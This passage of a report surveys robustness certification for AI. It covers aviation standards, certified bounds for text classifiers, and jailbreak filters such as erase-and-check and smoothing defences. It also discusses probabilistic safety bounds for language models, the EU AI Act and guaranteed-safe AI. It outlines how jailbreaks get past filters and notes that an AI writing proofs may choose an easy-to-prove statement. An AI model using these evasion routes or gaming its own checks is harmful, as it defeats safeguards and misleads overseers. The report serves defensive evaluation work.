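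Unmanned Airspace reported that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 that would ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early. On 28 September 2026, the agency had no draft policy on aircraft certification open for comment. Its research continues, and one project may suit proofs well. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly from GE, apply "Overarching Properties" to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Under this approach, an applicant argues that the specified behaviour is right, that the system meets the specification, and that anything extra in the system is harmless. A robustness proof could support the second argument, but the applicant also has to defend the specification itself, as the 737 MAX shows.

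Both regulators are waiting for a common industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In its slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee reported about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026, with supporting material to follow in June 2027.

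The first edition is meant to cover only supervised learning that stops before deployment, up to level C. For ground-based air traffic systems, the 2025 draft allows machine learning one assurance level higher than EASA's concept paper does, so meeting the standard might not satisfy the regulator. The committee's slides describe requirements, data quality and performance thresholds but do not mention formal proof. They also say that a deployed model is software and therefore either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This position is hard to reconcile with EASA's request for failure probabilities, and a provider who must satisfy both will need evidence of correctness as well as failure probabilities.

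None of these documents reports an approval that relied on a robustness proof. The worked examples in EASA's concept paper, such as a visual landing aid from Daedalean and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, are demonstrations. The lack of reported approvals is only weak evidence that there have been none, because without a published standard an applicant would have to agree privately with the regulator on the use of such a proof, and regulators do not usually publish those agreements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 report in the US transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI with confidence.

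### What other sectors can take over

A written operating domain is useful in any field. EASA wants applicants to define it, detect inputs outside it and keep the system safe when they occur. It acknowledges that detection is relatively simple for a few sensor readings and much harder for images. An X-ray provider could at least check the scanner model, the exposure and the patient's position automatically. Defining the domain also takes work, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) defines a more detailed one for airborne collision avoidance than earlier attempts did.

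Other fields can set safety targets the way aviation does if they can count both harm and exposure. Carmakers, for example, know how many hours people drive and how many die in crashes. A hiring system has no equivalent of a crash investigation, and most applicants it wrongly rejects never find out. An authority could still set a limit on wrongful rejections, but it could not base that limit on records of past harm, as aviation regulators did with accidents.

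Backups may be the most valuable practice to copy from aviation, because they reduce how much has to be proved about the network. Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent backup misses one in 100,000 of those failures. Together they fail once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as fog, the combined rate is about once in a million hours, a thousand times worse. A radiologist can be a backup for the X-ray classifier if they read the image before they see the classifier's answer.

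Aviation's caution is much harder to transfer to the AI Act. EASA is starting with components whose failure would do limited harm and will move to more critical ones as experience grows. The Act's high-risk duties apply from the start to uses that can do serious harm, and a provider may sell a system for such a use as soon as it meets those duties. Aviation regulators also take part in projects early, while most providers under Annex III of the Act assess their own systems.

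Aviation also differs in how it treats attackers. The joint committee has left information security out of the first edition of its standard and is preparing a separate report on it. The committee can start with weather, worn sensors and unusual traffic. A company that sells a malware filter or a traffic-sign classifier has to deal with deliberate manipulation in the first version of its product, and aviation has no finished method for it to adopt.

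## Whether certificates can reach language models and general-purpose AI

A large language model accepts any text and can reply with almost any text, whereas the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs and five possible answers. Nobody has a table of correct replies for a language model.

### Why text is harder

If every pixel of an X-ray changes by two steps out of 255, the image still shows the same patient. In a text, changing a single character can turn a dose of 5 mg into 50 mg. If the correct answer depends on that dose, a certificate that no single edit changes the model's answer would certify a mistake. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six leading models on 50 programming problems and found that their answers were often stable when they should not have been. The models still solved 85% of the versions that had lost much of their text when the problem's name stayed in the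 prompt, but they adapted their answer only 54% of the time when an edit reversed a key word.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that a fixed small distance, the basis of most image certificates, has no clear meaning for text. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the usual Gaussian noise is not well defined for words either, and parts of the input, such as the template around a user's message, have to stay fixed.

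The output makes certification just as difficult. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁶⁴⁰ possible replies of 128 tokens. Many may be equally good, so requiring proof that the reply never changes would be too strict. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which deals with tampered training data, adds that changing one token shifts the probabilities of all the tokens after it.

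*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that "harmful" has no complete formal definition. Every evaluation therefore uses a stand-in, such as a list of forbidden words or another model's judgement, and any guarantee applies only to that stand-in.

Agents, models that act through tools such as a browser or a payment system, are also harder to certify because each action changes what they see next. If every step carries an independent 0.1% risk of a harmful action, a task of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. Proofs about single pieces of advice did not guarantee that the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu was safe over a whole encounter, and an agent's surroundings are much harder to model than two aircraft.

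### Bounds under character and word changes

For text, the closest equivalent of an image certificate covers character edits instead of pixel changes. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures the distance between two texts by the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. Its theorem bounds how much a single edit can change a classifier's margin. If the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, the label stays the same under any two edits.

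One test of certification used a classifier that sorts news stories by topic. Ordinary accuracy was 74.8%, and certified accuracy was 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two. Testing every possible single edit, up to 85,686 altered texts per story, showed that the classifier was robust and correct on 62% of stories, so the certificate missed more than a third of these cases. Certification took about a hundredth of a second per text, compared with 29 seconds for the exhaustive test.

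The classifier had a single convolutional layer. Language models first use a tokenizer to group characters into tokens, and the theorem does not bound how one typo changes that grouping. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents this small classifier in its section on language models.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends certification to a much larger model, ChatGPT-3.5, by adapting randomized smoothing to words. The method trims a text to its most important words, keeps a random selection of those and replaces the rest with similar words. It makes many such copies, discards those whose meaning has strayed from the original and takes a vote on the label.

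Suppose the trimmed text has n words, of which each copy keeps s, and an attacker changes d words. The chance that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The attack can shift each label's share of the vote by at most Δ, so the label holds if its lead exceeds 2Δ. With 20 words and 4 kept, two changed words give Δ = 0.37, and the winner needs a lead of 74 percentage points. Three changed words push 2Δ above 1, and no lead is large enough.

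The average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news stories and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. Certifying each text took 1,000 altered copies. The certificates hold with 95% confidence, so up to one in twenty could be false even if the theorem applies.

There are good reasons to doubt the certified radius. The proof requires the copies of the original and the attacked text to be identical whenever none of the changed words is kept. But the method replaces the other words with synonyms, and a synonym of a changed word still carries the change. Blanking those words out would meet the requirement. Wang and colleagues also multiply Δ by a "stability factor" between 0 and 1, which enlarges the radius. That factor describes changes that preserve meaning, but an attacker's changes need not preserve it. The radius also applies to the trimmed text, although changing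 the full text could alter which words remain after trimming. An assessor should treat these figures as estimates until someone resolves these problems.

A weaker claim may be enough for accidental changes, such as a user's choice of formatting. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) offers certificates for random changes that preserve a prompt's meaning, but leaves long replies to future work.

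### Filters that check altered versions of a prompt

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. Many automated jailbreaks add a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents a filter called erase-and-check that exploits this by deleting tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit, and running a safety classifier on every shortened version. If the classifier flags any version, the filter blocks the prompt.

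The theorem holds because, if an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. If the classifier flags the original, the filter also blocks the attacked prompt, whatever tokens were added. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts therefore equals the classifier's ordinary accuracy on them, which was 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task.

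This is a far better result than image certificates achieve, and the reason is that the filter only has to be robust in one direction. Nobody gains much by making a harmless request look harmful. The price is extra computing and the risk of false alarms, both of which grow with the attacker's freedom:

| Where the attacker may add 20 tokens | Versions to check for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
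| In one block anywhere | About 2,000 |
| Scattered anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

If each check wrongly flagged a harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, the filter would block 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 86% with 2,000. Kumar and colleagues reduced this problem for DistilBERT by training it on shortened harmless prompts. For additions at the end of a prompt, the two versions of the filter passed 97% and 98% of harmless prompts.

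Other filters make randomly altered copies of a prompt and refuse if most of the copies lead to a refusal. The certificate for the best known of these, SmoothLLM, assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change.

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, drop that assumption, repair each altered copy before the model reads it, and prove a more general theorem. With N copies, the filter refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to a refusal with probability of at least

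½ + √( ln(1/ε) / 2N )

Under the theorem's bound, 99% success with ten copies requires each copy to succeed 98% of the time, while with 100 copies 65% is enough. An exact calculation for ten copies gives about 78%, so the bound is looser than its description as "tight" suggests. The theorem describes how voting improves a filter that already works on most copies. It can't establish that a new attack will fail on most copies, which is what a regulator would want to know. Lin and colleagues link the refusal rate to the amount of alteration through what they call a Lipschitz constant. Their argument requires the refusal rate to rise by a minimum amount, but a Lipschitz constant only limits how fast the rate can change.

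Even a sound filter certificate can fail to cover most misuse. Suppose a chatbot's provider certifies that its filter catches 92% of harmful requests whatever 20 tokens an attacker adds at the end. Of 1,000 people trying to misuse the chatbot, perhaps 100 add such a string. The others reword the request, use another language, add a longer text, spread the request over several innocent-looking messages, or hide it in a document the chatbot will read. The certificate guarantees that the filter catches about 92 of the 1,000 attempts, and it would still hold if all the others succeeded.

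Kezins and colleagues tried to make a certificate that covers a text's meaning instead of tokens added to it. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through three safety classifiers, the largest built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and recorded each text's representation just before the final layer. They then drew boxes around these representations and checked whether the final layer would flag every point inside. The check is exact and takes very little compute because a simple formula identifies the corner of each box with the lowest score.

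Every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the classifier would let through. This does not prove that a matching text exists, since nobody can turn such a point back into words and most of a box may contain no texts. A box without such a point would not prove much either, because a box can leave out most toxic texts. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that Kezins and colleagues had held back for testing.

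### Bounds on how often a model misbehaves

A provider can also bound how often the model misbehaves, without covering every input. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual procedure: define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample, judge the replies, and calculate a confidence interval. If 300 sampled prompts produce no harmful replies, the 3/n rule supports a claim that the rate of harmful replies is at most 1%. This procedure works for models of any size, but sampling one reply per prompt gives little information about the unlikely replies to that prompt.

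Wadhwa and colleagues calculate bounds on the probability of an acceptable reply directly from the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so its possible replies form a tree, and multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of that reply. Their tool, BEAVER, explores the most probable branches first and checks whether each finished reply is acceptable. Suppose the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 70%, the unacceptable ones 20%, and the unresolved branches the remaining 10%. The probability of an acceptable reply must then lie between 70% and 80%, and bounds calculated this way are valid whenever the tool stops.

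The tests covered five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The prompts combined ordinary test requests with system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a prompt counted as "risky" if the model had more than a 10% chance of giving a bad reply. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts about private email addresses were risky for every model. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all tasks, but it holds only for privacy. For insecure code, the figure was at least 27% for every model and at least 46% for the largest. The models differed most on toxicity, where the lower bounds ranged from 14% to at least 83%.

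BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt, and checked 300 prompts in parallel in under 25 minutes on one graphics chip (two chips for the largest model). This is little computation, but BEAVER cut off replies at 16 or 32 tokens, and the number of branches grows very quickly as replies get longer. It also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which most commercial services don't fully reveal.

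BEAVER also certified 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts as "safe" for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. But under this threshold, a "safe" prompt may still produce a toxic reply one time in ten. At that rate, a user who asks ten times would have a 65% chance of getting one. For a reply that helps somebody make a weapon, a regulator would need a threshold many orders of magnitude lower, which requires exploring far more of the tree.

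In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) first search for the rare bad replies, steering towards branches where the model's internal state resembles its state during harmful replies. The result holds even if the steering is wrong, because the probability of any bad reply the search finds is known. In one test, ordinary sampling found no bad replies and showed only that their rate was below about 5%, while the guided search proved that it was at least 6 in 10 million. Each experiment took about an hour on one chip.

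This method can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe. The rate it proves is a lower bound that depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. For the same prompt, the bound was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ at a temperature of 0.2 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ at 0.8. The true rates may differ less, but a certificate still has to fix the temperature.

The certificate also has to specify the distribution of prompts. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which small changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases. Testing on a distribution with only one formatting style would not reveal this. An attacker who reads the certificate can also choose prompts that are very unlikely under the distribution.

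Reading a model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether its final answer will be secure. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and used BEAVER to bound the answers that could follow. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still certified risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

Narrow products may be easier to certify. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a system such as a customer service bot produces text outside its intended domain, even when an attacker writes the prompt. Such a bound is probably the most useful kind of claim for a company that needs a language model for one task, but it gives up the generality that makes a general-purpose model worth regulating separately.

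### What Article 55 and the Code of Practice ask for

A hiring system built on a language model is still a high-risk system, so Article 15 applies to it. Nolte and colleagues place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, so a filter certificate would support compliance with the article's paragraph on attacks.

Article 55 of the AI Act covers the underlying model if it is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks.

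The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its safety and security chapter asks every signatory to assess four risks: loss of human control, serious cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories define risk tiers in advance, evaluate the model against them with a safety margin, and report to the Commission's AI Office why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. Suitable evidence includes benchmarks, attacks by expert testers, simulations, and studies of how much the model helps people carry out a harmful task.

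The Code does not require certificates. It does ask for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, and its examples of safeguards include techniques that give high-assurance quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour. A provider could therefore file any of the three kinds of guarantee, but each would fill only part of the file:

| Guarantee | Possible use under the Code | What the provider would still have to show |
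|---|---|---|
| Label unchanged under small edits | Robustness of a small safety classifier | That the classifier recognises harmful requests, and that attackers stay within the edits |
| Filter that catches altered prompts | Strength of one safeguard | That other jailbreaks fail, and that nobody can remove the filter |
| Bound on the rate of a behaviour | A model evaluation | That the prompts and the judge represent the risk, and that longer replies are as safe |

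None of these certificates would satisfy Article 55 on its own. BEAVER's tests covered leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language, which have little to do with most of the Code's four risks. Article 55 also concerns what a model could do if somebody stole its weights or retrained it, and a proof about a filter would not apply if a thief ran the model without that filter.

A provider that doesn't follow the Code, or a harmonised standard once one exists, must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. Certificates could strengthen its evidence, but it would still need most of the evaluations the Code describes.

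### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers think regulators should eventually demand much more. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose that an AI system come with a quantified guarantee about its effects. This requires three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
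- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
- A verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In Julian and Kochenderfer's aircraft study, the world model described how the aircraft move, and the specification was that they never collide.

Andrew Dickson makes the opposing case in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model that connects the symbols to the world. The threats people fear most, such as an engineered disease, involve human bodies and societies that nobody can model precisely. Even with perfect knowledge of the laws of nature, the verifier would need accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Writing the specification is no easier, since it would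 have to define harm to people mathematically.

Supporters reply that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as the outcomes it allows include the real one, because the guarantee covers all of them. A monitor can switch to a simple backup when observations stop matching the model. Supporters also propose starting with bounded tasks, such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already trust mathematical models. They argue that tests alone would be a poor basis for trusting a system that may be more capable than its testers.

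These replies are convincing for the grid but much less so for a general-purpose assistant. A model that allows for everything a conversation might lead to will almost always include a harmful outcome, so the verifier could almost never approve the assistant. The main disagreement is over how much of the useful work society wants from AI could be done by systems confined to areas with good models. If they could do most of it, the programme could matter a great deal even if nobody ever certifies a general-purpose assistant.

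The largest public investment is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It set out to fund languages for writing world models, tools for checking proofs, and trials in specific industries. By late 2026, neither it nor any other project appears to have produced a guarantee of this kind for a leading general-purpose model. The strongest published bounds for large language models, such as BEAVER's, contain no world model. They cover the text a model writes, but not what happens when somebody acts on it.

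### When AI writes the proofs

One of the best arguments against this programme used to be that proofs took too much work. Experts could spend years verifying a modest piece of software. AI systems now write long, difficult proofs that a computer can check, so people need to trust only the checker.

This should make verified software much cheaper to produce. AI could help extend the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues to more kinds of layer. It could also prove properties of the ordinary software around an agent. For example, a payment gateway might come with a proof that it never releases more than €500 a day, whatever the model outputs, although an attacker could still steal that amount every day. This kind of guarantee is probably the most practical one for agents today, because proving it does not require analysing the model.

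Proving something about a particular network is usually hard because there are so many cases, and even a clever proof writer can't always avoid checking them. AI may find better bounds that rule out more cases at once, but verification remains NP-complete, and every retrained model needs a new proof.

Many of the claims people would like to prove about language models are false. When BEAVER shows that a model leaks private addresses in response to 42% of a set of prompts, no one can certify that it doesn't without first changing the model.

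Even if proofs become easy to produce, someone still has to decide which statement to prove. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, reviewed 121 works and found none that formally specified how to correct a published verdict, although professional fact-checkers do this regularly. A rule such as "Do not help anyone cause serious harm" is much vaguer. An AI system can draft a specification, but if it also writes the proof, it may choose a statement that is easy to prove. The checker would accept the proof, so a person would still have to read the theorem and decide whether it rules out the harm in question.
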